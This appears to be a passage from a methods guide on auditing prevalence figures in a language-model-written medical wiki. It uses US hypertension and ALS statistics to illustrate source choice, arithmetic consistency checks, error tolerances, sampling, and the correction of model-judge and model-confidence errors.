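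The factor for converting an old figure to the new definition varies between populations, because it depends on how many people have readings between the two thresholds. The change multiplied the American prevalence by 1.4. In Iran it raised the prevalence from 29.9% to 53.7%, a factor of 1.8, according to *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services*.

A second official figure also rounds to 32%. In *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults*, Samanic, Barbour and colleagues report that 32.4% of adults in the 2017 BRFSS telephone survey said a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure. This method misses the many people who don't know their blood pressure is raised, but it includes people who were once diagnosed and now have normal blood pressure without medication. In the 2021–2023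 NHANES data, 59.2% of adults with hypertension knew they had it, and this group made up 28% of all adults. In the 2023 telephone survey, 34.0% of adults reported a diagnosis, according to America's Health Rankings. People whose blood pressure has returned to normal could explain some of the difference, although the two surveys also reach different people.

Lowering the threshold hardly affected what people reported. Sekkarie, Fang and colleagues found the same age-adjusted prevalence, 30.1%, in 2017 and 2021 (*Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults*). They suggest this may be because doctors take time to adopt new guidelines, some guidelines still use 140/90, and people saw doctors less often during the pandemic.

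Age adjustment lowers the figure again. It shows what the prevalence would be if the population had a standard mix of ages, which lets researchers compare places or years fairly. US agencies use the population of 2000, in which about 42% of adults were 18 to 39, 36% were 40 to 59 and 22% were older. The measured prevalences in these groups are now 23.4%, 52.5% and 71.6%, so the adjusted figure is

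0.42 × 23.4 + 0.36 × 52.5 + 0.22 × 71.6 = 44.5%

This matches the CDC's published figure. It is lower than 47.7% because Americans are older now than they were in 2000. A sentence about how many people have hypertension today needs the unadjusted figure.

| Survey | Who counts as having hypertension | Unadjusted | Age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, 2011–2014 | 140/90 or higher, or on medication | 31.9% | |
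| NHANES, 2011–2014 | 130/80 or higher, or on medication | 45.6% | |
| NHANES, 2017–March 2020 | 130/80 or higher, or on medication | 48.1% | |
| NHANES, August 2021–August 2023 | 130/80 or higher, or on medication | 47.7% | 44.5% |
| BRFSS, 2017 | Ever told by a health professional | 32.4% | 29.9% |
| BRFSS, 2021 | Ever told by a health professional | | 30.1% |
| BRFSS, 2023 | Ever told by a health professional | 34.0% | |

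The choice of years matters much less than the definition. Under the same definition, measured prevalence changed by about two percentage points in a decade. Age-adjusted figures can also differ slightly within the same survey year. For 2017, Sekkarie and colleagues report 30.1% and Samanic and colleagues report 29.9%, probably because they excluded different respondents.

Some official figures cover a different population from the claim being checked. The World Health Organization's indicator *Age-standardized prevalence of hypertension among adults aged 30-79 years (%)* leaves out adults under 30 and over 79, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about all adults.

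### Reaching a verdict

The claim as restated is refuted, because the current figure under the current American definition is 47.7%. But the checker should record that 32% matches both the measured prevalence at 140/90 and the share of people who reported a diagnosis in 2017. An editor could then either change the number to 47.7% or keep 32% and state the definition and dates. Either way, the line needs a source.

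This note also helps with checking the rest of the knowledge base. A number that matches nothing in the literature suggests that the model guessed, so its other figures are suspect too. If the number instead fits an older definition, the model may have learned a real figure and lost the context, and the next figures to check are those for other conditions whose definitions have changed. The match can't prove where the model got the number, and in this case two possible sources fit equally well.

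A checker should accept an alternative reading of a figure only if it keeps the population in the sentence and uses a definition that a reader might reasonably have in mind. With looser rules, a checker could justify almost any number. For example, if the figure had been 40%, it would have matched the self-reported prevalence of high blood pressure among people aged 45 to 64, which was 40.5% in 2017, but it would still have been wrong to accept it on that basis in a sentence about all adults.

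### Which sources to trust

A search often finds several figures, and the checker has to choose one as the reference value. The order below is a reasonable starting point.

| Source | Why use it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Disease registry, or national survey with measurements | It counts or examines people in the right population | Missed cases and people who declined to take part |
| Systematic review | It gathers all the studies and shows how much they differ | Whether it combines different definitions |
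| Modelled estimate, such as the Global Burden of Disease | It covers countries and years that nobody surveyed | Whether any data came from the country in question |
| Single study | It may be the only one | How it chose its participants |

The Global Burden of Disease project estimates how common hundreds of diseases are in nearly every country. Its estimates can be better than any single survey when a country has good surveys. For countries without them, a statistical model fills the gap using data from elsewhere. The result is an informed guess, though it looks just as precise in a table, so a knowledge-base figure that agrees with it could still be wrong.

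The ranking applies only to sources that cover the same population, so a single study from Kenya is usually better evidence about Kenya than an American registry. News articles, encyclopedias and fact sheets don't belong in the ranking because they repeat other people's figures, but they are useful for finding the original source.

Two checklists help to judge what the search finds. For a survey or other single study, JBI's *Checklist for Prevalence Studies* (2020), from an Australian research organisation, has nine questions:

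1. Did the researchers draw participants from a suitable list or population?
2. Did they choose them in an appropriate way, usually at random?
3. Was the sample large enough?
4. Do they describe the people and the setting in detail?
5. Did all subgroups take part at similar rates?
6. Did they use a valid method to identify the condition?
7. Did they apply it in the same way to everyone?
8. Was the statistical analysis appropriate, with numerators, denominators and confidence intervals?
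9. Was the response rate adequate, or did they deal properly with a low one?

The reviewer answers each question with yes, no, unclear or not applicable, then includes the study, excludes it or looks for more information. The form doesn't produce a score. The bixonimania preprint would have failed the first question because it never says who was counted.

NHANES does well on questions 6 and 7, because trained staff take up to three readings, following the same procedure for everyone. It does worse on question 9, because the response rate for the examination fell from 68.5% in 2013–2014 to 25.6% in 2021–2023 (Hardy, 2024). The National Center for Health Statistics weights the results to allow for non-participation, but weighting can't correct for a difference in blood pressure between participants and non-participants that is unrelated to the characteristics used to set the weights. Reassuringly,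 the previous round, with a response rate of 46.9%, gave nearly the same prevalence. The newest figure is still the natural reference value here, though its only clear advantage over 48.1% is that it is more recent.

For question 3, JBI gives a formula for the number of people a study needs:

*n* = *Z*² × *P*(1 − *P*) ÷ *d*²

*P* is the expected prevalence, *d* is the acceptable error and *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A simple random sample needs about 2,400 people to measure a prevalence of 47.7% to within 2 percentage points, and about 4.2 million to measure the prevalence of ALS, 9.1 per 100,000, to within a tenth of its value. No survey examines that many people, so the best evidence on rare diseases usually comes from registries.

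The GATHER guideline by Stevens and colleagues is the relevant checklist for an estimate that combines several sources. Authors who follow it define the measure, population and period, describe every data source, explain the calculation with its formulas, state which kinds of uncertainty they included, and explain why a new estimate differs from the previous one. A checker can use the list of data sources to see whether the estimate for a country uses any cases counted there. Stevens and colleagues did not design GATHER for single surveys. Following it gives readers what they need to judge an estimate, but they warn that it is not a sign of quality.

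### When good sources disagree

Two reliable sources can give very different figures for what looks like the same statistic. According to the CDC's fact page, about one in six adults with high blood pressure don't know they have it. The National Center for Health Statistics puts the share at about 41%. A likely explanation is that the one-in-six figure uses a higher threshold for high blood pressure, since people with very high readings are more likely to have been diagnosed, but the page doesn't give its threshold.

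When two figures differ, the checker should first compare their definitions, populations, dates and age adjustment, because differences in these often explain the gap. If they don't, the knowledge base can give both figures with their sources, or give the one from the better study and mention the other. Averaging figures that measure different things is a mistake. The average of 17% and 41%, for example, is 29%, which may not be right under any definition.

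If the sources disagree by more than the tolerance and there is no reason to prefer one, the claim cannot be verified as a single number. The sources might still support a range.

### ALS: what a registry counts and what it misses

The second invented line is "ALS affects about 5 in 100,000 Americans". The reference value should come from the National ALS Registry, which the US government compiles from the records of Medicare (the public insurance programme mainly for older people) and the veterans' health and benefits systems. Patients can also add themselves online.

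The registry identified about 21,700 people with ALS in 2018, or 6.6 per 100,000. Its researchers used a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many it had missed. Suppose two lists each contain 100 patients, and 50 patients appear on both. List A contains half of the people on list B, so it probably contains about half of all patients, which makes the total about 200. The two lists together contain 150 names, so about 50 patients are missing from both. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation to estimate a total of 29,824 patients, or 9.1 per 100,000.

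The simple version assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If people who use one system tend not to use another, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. The registry's researchers tried to allow for such links, but acknowledge that the method can be biased. Still, 9.1 is probably closer to the truth than 6.6, because the registry certainly misses some privately insured patients. This is an exception to the ranking above, because a model-based estimate is better here than the registry's own count.

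The recalled 5 per 100,000 is close to the registry's 2016 count of 16,424 people, or 5.2 per 100,000. The rise to 6.6 by 2018 doesn't show that ALS became more common, because the registry had widened its case definition in between. It added "likely" cases, such as people whose only evidence of ALS was a single prescription for a drug used to treat it. The recalled figure is another real one without its context, an incomplete count from about a decade ago. An editor should replace it with 9.1 per 100,000 in 2018, which includes an allowance for missed cases.

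According to CDC's *National ALS Registry Dashboard*, the latest prevalence data are from 2018 and the latest incidence data are from 2014 to 2016. The dashboard also shows 34,720 cases for 2026, but this is a projection. In *Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis estimated prevalence cases from 2022 to 2030*, the registry's researchers used the 2018 estimates to project an increase from 32,893 cases in 2022 to 36,308 in 2030. A knowledge base that gives the 2026 figure as a count would mislabel it, even if the projection turns out to be accurate.

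### Checking prevalence against incidence and duration

If a page gives a disease's prevalence, its incidence and how long it lasts, the three should fit together. Suppose a disease is in a *steady state*, which means that as many people develop it each year as recover or die. In a population of *N* people with prevalence *P*, *N*(1 − *P*) people are at risk, and they develop the disease at the incidence rate *I*. If the disease lasts *D* years on average, a fraction 1/*D* of the *NP* patients leave the group each year. Setting the two flows equal gives *I* × *N*(1 − *P*) = *NP*/*D*, or

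*P* ÷ (1 − *P*) = *I* × *D*

For a rare disease, 1 − *P* is almost exactly 1, so the prevalence is almost exactly incidence times duration. For a common disease, the prevalence is much lower than that. If 4 in every 100 people at risk develop a disease each year and it lasts 20 years, *I* × *D* is 0.8, but the prevalence is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%.

Vasta, Callegaro and colleagues (2025), in *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Prevalence Projection in 2040*, used the simple version to estimate how long patients in various countries live with ALS. For the US, they divided a prevalence of 9.1 per 100,000 by an incidence of 1.6 per 100,000 a year and got 5.7 years. That seems too long. In the Italian registry that Vasta and colleagues know best, the same calculation gives 3.4 years for 2019, and half of the patients who died did so within 20 months of diagnosis. The average should be longer than this median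 because a few patients live for many years, but probably not as long as 5.7 years.

The likely reason is that the American prevalence figure includes an estimate of missed patients, while the incidence figure does not. When both numbers come from the registry's 2016 counts, dividing prevalence by incidence gives 16,424 ÷ 4,861, or 3.4 years, the same as in Italy.

ALS is not quite in a steady state, since patients in the Italian registry have been living longer and populations are ageing. But the illness is short enough that this has little effect. If the number of new cases grew by 1% a year and patients lived an average of 3.4 years, the formula would be off by only about 3%.

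So a mismatch means that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, that they cover different populations or use different definitions, or that the disease is far from a steady state, but it doesn't show which. Vasta and colleagues' results for other countries range from 1.4 years in Malta to 6.3 in Cyprus. Differences in care could explain some of this gap, but differences in counting are a more likely cause of such a large one, and Malta's figure is based on only about 15 patients.

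A match proves even less, because errors in the two figures can cancel out. A registry that misses a quarter of both new and existing cases will still give the right duration. The check is best at catching places where a model has confused one measure with another. If a model writes that ALS has a prevalence of 5 per 100,000, an annual incidence of 5 per 100,000 and an average survival of three years, it has probably used the same number for both prevalence and incidence.

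People make this mistake too. ALS News Today's *Number of US ALS cases expected to increase 10% this decade* reports that prevalence should rise by about 0.1 per 100,000 a year, and explains this as one more person per million developing ALS each year. The projection is that the number of people living with ALS will rise by about one per million each year. Far more people than that develop the disease each year, but deaths offset most of the new cases.

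### Other checks that need only arithmetic

Dividing the number of cases by the prevalence gives the size of the population, which can be checked against the actual figure. For hypertension, 119.9 million ÷ 0.481 is 249 million, which is about right for American adults. The same count with a prevalence of 32% would imply 375 million adults, more than the entire US population of about 340 million. The 34,720 ALS cases projected for 2026 work out to 10.2 per 100,000, which fits between the projected rates of 9.9 for 2022 and 10.5 for 2030.

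The weighted average of the subgroups must match the total, as in the diabetes example with Model B. In the 2021–2023 survey, hypertension affected 50.8% of men and 44.6% of women. About half of adults are women, so the total should be about 47.7%, which matches the survey's figure. A page that gave these two figures with a total of 32% would be wrong, because an average can't be lower than both of the numbers being averaged.

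Reliable sources sometimes fail this check. The CDC's fact page lists rates for high blood pressure of 50% for men, 42.1% for women and 48.1% overall, which would fit together only if 76% of adults were men. Its footnotes show that the total and the breakdown come from different analyses. The ALS registry's estimates for 2018 are 10.5 per 100,000 for men, 8.7 for women and 9.1 overall, which would fit only if men were 22% of the population. The researchers estimated the missed cases separately for each sex and for everyone together, and expected the results to differ. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the sources before deleting anything.

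A relative risk can't be greater than 1 divided by the risk in the comparison group, because no risk can exceed 100%. Hypertension affects 23.4% of Americans aged 18 to 39, so no group's prevalence can be more than 4.3 times theirs. Among those aged 60 and over, the prevalence is 71.6%, which is 3.1 times as high, but the odds ratio is 8.3. The claim that older adults are "eight times as likely" to have hypertension is wrong because 8.3 is the odds ratio, not the relative risk.

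Published papers report many such odds ratios. The Iranian study gives one of 7.97 for people aged 75 and over, whose prevalence was 82.4%. If the comparison group was the youngest, at 30.7%, the ratio of the two prevalences is only 2.7. When a paper gives an odds ratio and the risk *p*₀ in the comparison group, an approximate conversion is

relative risk ≈ odds ratio ÷ (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio)

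which here gives 2.5. The result differs slightly from 2.7, probably because the paper adjusted its odds ratio for other characteristics.

**Attributable fraction.** The share of cases that a risk factor causes depends on how common the factor is (*p*) and on its relative risk (*RR*):

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

Suppose a page says that 32% of adults have hypertension, that hypertension doubles the risk of some disease, and that it causes half of all cases of that disease. The formula gives a share of 0.32 ÷ 1.32, or 24% of cases, so the three statements conflict. For hypertension to cause half of the cases at that prevalence, the relative risk would have to be about 4.1.

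Changing the prevalence to 47.7% would raise the fraction to 32%, but the prevalence and the relative risk must use the same definition of high blood pressure. If the study behind the relative risk used the 140/90 threshold, its figure doesn't apply to the larger group, which includes many people with only slightly raised blood pressure. The formula also assumes that the factor causes the disease and that the relative risk isn't distorted by other differences between the groups. The fractions for several risk factors can add up to more than 100% without any error, because a case that needed two causes counts towards both.

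### Choosing a tolerance

The acceptable error in a recalled figure depends on how accurately the true figure can be measured. The table shows which figures would pass under two simple rules.

| Rule | Hypertension (reference value 47.7%) | ALS (reference value 9.1 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the reference value | 42.9% to 52.5% | 8.2 to 10.0 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 31.8% to 71.6% | 6.1 to 13.7 |

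A tolerance of 10%, as in the Sanofi test, works well for hypertension. It accepts all the measured estimates at 130/80, including the age-adjusted one, and rejects 32%. The ratio rule is too loose for such a common condition because it would accept 32% and miss the change of definition. For even more common conditions, the ratio rule's upper limit can exceed 100%.

The 10% rule is too strict for ALS. It would reject the registry's own count of 6.6 and also 7.7, the registry's middle estimate for 2017 after allowing for missed cases. The 2018 count and the 2018 estimate differ by a factor of about 1.4, so a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable limit. It accepts figures that a careful researcher might have published and rejects the recalled 5 per 100,000, which a factor of 2 would accept. A ratio also treats errors in both directions equally. Half and double the true value are both off by a factor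 of 2, but in percentages they are 50% too low and 100% too high.

A third rule accepts a figure that lies within the reference value's confidence interval. This is fair when a small sample is the main source of error, as in a single study of a few dozen cases, but it works badly for very large studies. The interval for the 2017 telephone survey was 32.1% to 32.7%, so a model that correctly rounded 32.4% to 32% would fail. For a registry with 21,700 cases, an interval that reflects only chance would be much too narrow, because chance adds an error of only about 1%, while missed cases could account for more than a quarter of the total.

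If the recalled figure is a range, the checker could test whether it overlaps the reference interval, but the rule also needs a limit on width, such as an upper end no more than twice the lower one. Otherwise, a model could pass every time by giving very wide ranges. For example, "between 1 and 50 per 100,000" includes the right answer for ALS but is almost useless to the reader.

For common conditions, a good default tolerance is 10% or the confidence interval, whichever is wider. For rare conditions, it is a factor of 1.5, or more if good sources differ by more than that. There is no natural boundary between common and rare, but a practical choice is 1 in 2,000, a threshold European regulators use for rare diseases. A condition just above it may still be hard to count, in which case the spread among good sources is a better guide to the tolerance than the prevalence.

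## Auditing a whole knowledge base: a worked example

Checking one figure properly can take twenty minutes or more, so checking every figure in an encyclopedia is a large job. An auditor has to choose which figures to check and then work out what the results imply about the rest. In this example, which is invented along with the audit's results, a language model wrote a medical wiki from memory, with 400 pages, 2,000 numerical claims and no sources.

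### Listing the claims

The auditors begin with an inventory, a table with one row per claim and the same fields in every row. One row might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim number and page | 417, Hypertension |
| Sentence | "Hypertension affects about 32% of US adults" |
| Measure and value | Prevalence (type not stated), 32% |
| Population and place | Adults, United States |
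| Period | Not stated |
| Case definition | Not stated |
| Group | Common disease |
| Stakes | Ordinary |
| Verdict, reference value, source, date of check | Empty until someone checks it |

A model can draft the inventory, but a person should check it line by line against a few pages, because automatic extraction misses things. LLMpedia's judge took at most ten claims from each article and skipped hedged sentences. Figures expressed in words, such as "doubles the risk" or "one in five", are also easy to miss.

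Once the table exists, a program can run the arithmetic checks from the previous section on all 2,000 claims. It can also find pages that give different values for the same statistic. At least one of those values must be wrong or lack context.

### Checking the dangerous figures first

A wrong figure for how often a drug causes birth defects could change what a pregnant woman takes, while a wrong prevalence for a harmless skin condition will mainly embarrass the publisher. For each claim, the auditors therefore ask what a reader might do with the number and what would happen if the true value were half or twice as large. High-stakes claims include drug risks, the chance that a symptom signals an emergency, and any number that a diagnostic program would use directly. The auditors should judge the stakes without considering whether the number looks right, because a believable wrong number is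 the most likely to mislead someone.

This wiki has 200 high-stakes claims, and the auditors check every one. They find 152 supported, 30 refuted and 18 unverifiable. These results need no margin of error for those 200 claims, but they are a poor guide to the other 1,800, which cover different subjects.

### Sampling the other 1,800

The auditors divide the remaining claims into three groups and check one in nine from each, chosen at random. The confidence intervals come from Wilson's formula, as in the Sanofi example.

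| Group | Claims | Checked | Refuted | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease | 900 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Rare disease | 540 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16% to 37% |
| Risk factor | 360 | 40 | 7 | 17.5% | 9% to 32% |
| All | 1,800 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

About 270 of the 1,800 figures (15%) are probably wrong, and the auditors have found 30 of them. Another 20 of the sampled figures were unverifiable. If an editor would delete those too, 25% of the figures need attention. The auditors should report both rates, because "error rate" could mean either.

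*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) also recommends intervals over single estimates, but warns that so-called exact intervals are wider than they need to be. The warning is right in general, but with 200 checks the choice of interval hardly matters. The exact interval here is 10% to 21%.

The overall rate is a simple average only because the auditors sampled every group at the same rate. If they had checked 67 claims from each group and found the same error rates, they would need to weight each rate by the group's size:

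0.5 × 8% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 15%

Without the weights, the answer would be 17%, because rare diseases would count for too much.

A wiki can contain wrong figures even if a sample turns up none. If 3% of its figures were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048. An error-free sample of 100 is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 60 wrong figures in a wiki of 2,000 claims. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 checks with no errors.

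**Sample size.** The formula in JBI's checklist for prevalence studies also works for an error rate. With an expected rate of 15%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 196 checks and a margin of 2.5 points takes 784. In a very large knowledge base, halving the margin quadruples the number of checks. In a small one, the auditors can divide the formula's answer, *n*, by 1 + *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of claims. This reduces the 784 checks to about 546. A margin of 5 points for each of the three groups would take about 425 checks in total.

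Lower error rates take more checks to measure if the margin of error has to shrink in proportion to the rate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers a target of getting within 20% of the true rate. That takes about 540 checks if the rate is 15% and about 9,500 if it is 1%. An auditor who expects very few errors in a wiki of this size might as well check nearly everything.

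Checking several claims on the same page saves time, because an auditor who has found the ALS registry for one figure can use it for the next. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a method that picks pages with a probability proportional to their number of claims, then checks up to a fixed number of claims on each. However, errors on one page tend to occur together. If auditors checked four claims on each of 50 pages, and the correlation between errors on a page were 0.2, their 200 checks would estimate the error rate only as precisely as 200 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 125 independent ones.

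### Running a model judge on every claim

A model judge can check all 1,800 claims with the split, retrieve and verify method that LLMpedia's audit used. Suppose it flags 270 of them, or 15%, as wrong. It will have flagged some correct claims and missed some wrong ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

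The correction needs two rates. Here, sensitivity is the share of wrong figures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of the others that it leaves alone. (Lee and colleagues define "positive" as correct, so the two names swap places in their paper.) If *t* is the true share of wrong figures, then

flagged share = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

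*t* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, this is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5%.

The two rates come from claims that people have checked. The auditors already have 400 of those, 200 high-stakes and 200 sampled, so they run the judge on them and count:

| People's verdict | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
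|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Supported or unverifiable | 17 | 323 | 340 |

Sensitivity is 51 ÷ 60 = 85%, and specificity is 323 ÷ 340 = 95%. The people must reach their verdicts without seeing the judge's, unlike the annotator in LLMpedia's audit.

At the corrected rate, about 225 of the 1,800 figures would be wrong. The judge would have flagged 191 of them, along with 79 figures that were not wrong. An editor who deleted everything it flagged would lose those 79 usable figures and keep the 34 wrong ones it missed. The flags work better as a list of what to check next.

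Lee and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both rates. Here it gives a range of about 9% to 16%, narrower than the 11% to 21% from the human sample alone. About two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 400 human-checked claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction in practice. A model judge looked for similar comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, and its rates came from a human-checked subset (61 of 70 and 91 of 94). To get an interval, the researchers resampled whole papers rather than single pairs, 10,000 times. An auditor whose claims cluster by page could resample whole pages in the same way.

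The correction fails when the judge flags very few figures. A judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of the figures in a wiki with no errors, so a flagged share of 4% would give a negative error rate. LLMpedia's judge refuted only 1.2% of the claims in the random sample, so its specificity must be close to 99% or better. But 129 reviewed verdicts are too few to show how many false claims it missed, and without that number nobody can correct the 1.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case: a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions reported no errors in one batch. Such a result doesn't show how high the true error rate could be unless people have checked some of the same output.

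Borrowing the two rates from another project is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the human-checked set has a different share of errors, as long as the judge's behaviour depends only on whether a claim is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found cases where it depended on much more. Fiedler scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with one set of rates made the more accurate model look clearly worse.

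The wiki's audit may have a milder version of this problem, because half of its human-checked claims are high-stakes and the judge may handle those differently. The judge may also be less accurate on rare diseases. If it flagged 30% of the rare-disease figures, the pooled rates would give an error rate of 31%. But if its specificity on rare diseases were only 85%, because good sources disagree so often, the correct error rate would be 21%.

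### Whether a model's doubt shows where to look

The audit would take much less work if the model could identify which of its figures are likely to be wrong. One way to test whether it can is to ask for a range with each figure. If the model gives 99% intervals for a hundred figures, about 99 of the intervals should contain the true value.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from school science contests, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% intervals, and 64% when it was asked for 99%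 intervals.

Epstein and colleagues correct the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges should be. Suppose people have checked nine of the wiki's prevalences, and the model has given an 80% interval for each. The auditors score each interval by how far the true value lies outside it, in percentage points. An interval of 6% to 9% with a true value of 12% scores 3. If the true value is inside, the score is zero or negative. In order, the nine scores are

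−2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 12

Only four of the nine intervals contain the true figure. To reach 80%, the auditors multiply 0.8 by 10, which is one more than the number of scores, and take the eighth score, 5. They then widen every new interval by 5 points at each end, so 10% to 14% becomes 5% to 19%. For rare diseases, it makes more sense to use logarithms, which widens each interval by a factor instead of a fixed number of points.

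The method needs at least 19 checked figures for 95% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals. It guarantees those rates only on average, and only for figures like the ones people checked. Intervals that are right 95% of the time overall could still fail often for rare diseases. A range of 5% to 19% may reflect the real uncertainty but is too wide to be much use in an encyclopedia.

Larger models are still overconfident about health figures. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 population statistics, half of them about health. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. More reasoning did not reliably help. The questions were hard because the researchers chose statistics that do not appear word for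 word in published sources, but many subgroup figures in a medical wiki are just as obscure. Hobor and colleagues write that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. Their formula actually makes them 4 to 10 times as wide, because it adds the multiplied width on both sides of the estimate.

Still, an overconfident model could be useful if it were less confident about the figures it gets wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that eleven models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, with the largest gap on hard questions. In one test based on US life tables, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They gave a 34% chance of being within one year, when the real chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when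 the real chance was 92%. The five reasoning models were much better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Results on medical exam questions also differ sharply between models. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many of each model's errors a reader would miss by checking only the lower-confidence answers.

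| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 99% |

Low confidence would have been a good guide to GPT-5's errors but useless for finding Mistral's. However, when Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose the new option only 19% of the time, although its average confidence fell to 69%. A disease whose cases nobody has ever counted poses a similar problem, because there is no right number for the model to give.

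The auditors can use the random sample to test whether a model's confidence ratings help find errors in their wiki. They have a current model rate its confidence in each of the 200 figures. Suppose it gives low ratings to 50 of them, and those 50 include 20 of the sample's 30 errors. Checking the lowest-rated quarter of the whole wiki would then find about two-thirds of the errors. About 7% of the remaining figures (10 of 150 in the sample) would still be wrong. The ratings are therefore a reasonable way to decide which figures to check first, but the high-stakes figures need checking whatever their rating.

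### Why agreement can mislead

Another shortcut is to ask the same question many times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models that answered each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent and about equally accurate.

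This is consistent with the earlier finding that Gemini 3 Pro made far fewer errors when it abstained after giving two different answers. Disagreement is a good reason to check a figure, but a model that has learned the wrong number will keep repeating it, so agreement is only a weak reason to skip the check.

Asking a second model helps less than one might hope, because both may have learned the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

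share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The wiki's judge accepts 15% of wrong figures. A second judge that was just as good and made independent errors would leave only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, unflagged by either. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is 6%. Of the 225 wrong figures, that means 14 get past both judges instead of 5.

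Using models from different developers reduces the correlation, but not by enough to matter much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs in the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. It is usually better to choose a second judge for its accuracy than for how much it differs from the first.

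They also suggest a test that requires no reference values. An auditor asks both models whether a disease affects more than 5 in 100,000 people, then separately whether it affects 5 in 100,000 or fewer. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. If both accept only the false statement, the test misses the error.

A larger panel has the same weakness. For 98% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, less than the best single model's 91%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

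Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this somewhat, because they offer only a few wrong options. Two models that independently invented a prevalence would seldom pick the same number, so when several models agree on an unusual figure, they probably learned it from the same texts. Those texts may still be wrong, as with the claim that 1% of people have schizophrenia.

### Replacing, qualifying or deleting a figure

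For each refuted or unverifiable figure, the editor has three choices:

- **Replace it** if a better figure exists, such as the 47.7% for hypertension.
- **Qualify it** if it is right under a definition or for a period that the sentence leaves out, as 32% is for hypertension.
- **Delete it** if a proper search finds no count behind it.

A phrase such as "no reliable estimate" should replace any deleted prevalence figure, and the wiki's template has to allow this. If the field is left blank, the next editor or model may fill it with another guess.

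The inventory then becomes the wiki's maintenance record. It should list each figure's source, the years the data cover, the case definition, and the date of the last check. The data years and the check date need separate fields, because a figure checked yesterday may be based on data from 2018. If one survey supports figures on the pages for hypertension, stroke and kidney disease, all three entries should refer to the same source record, so that an editor who updates one page can find the others.

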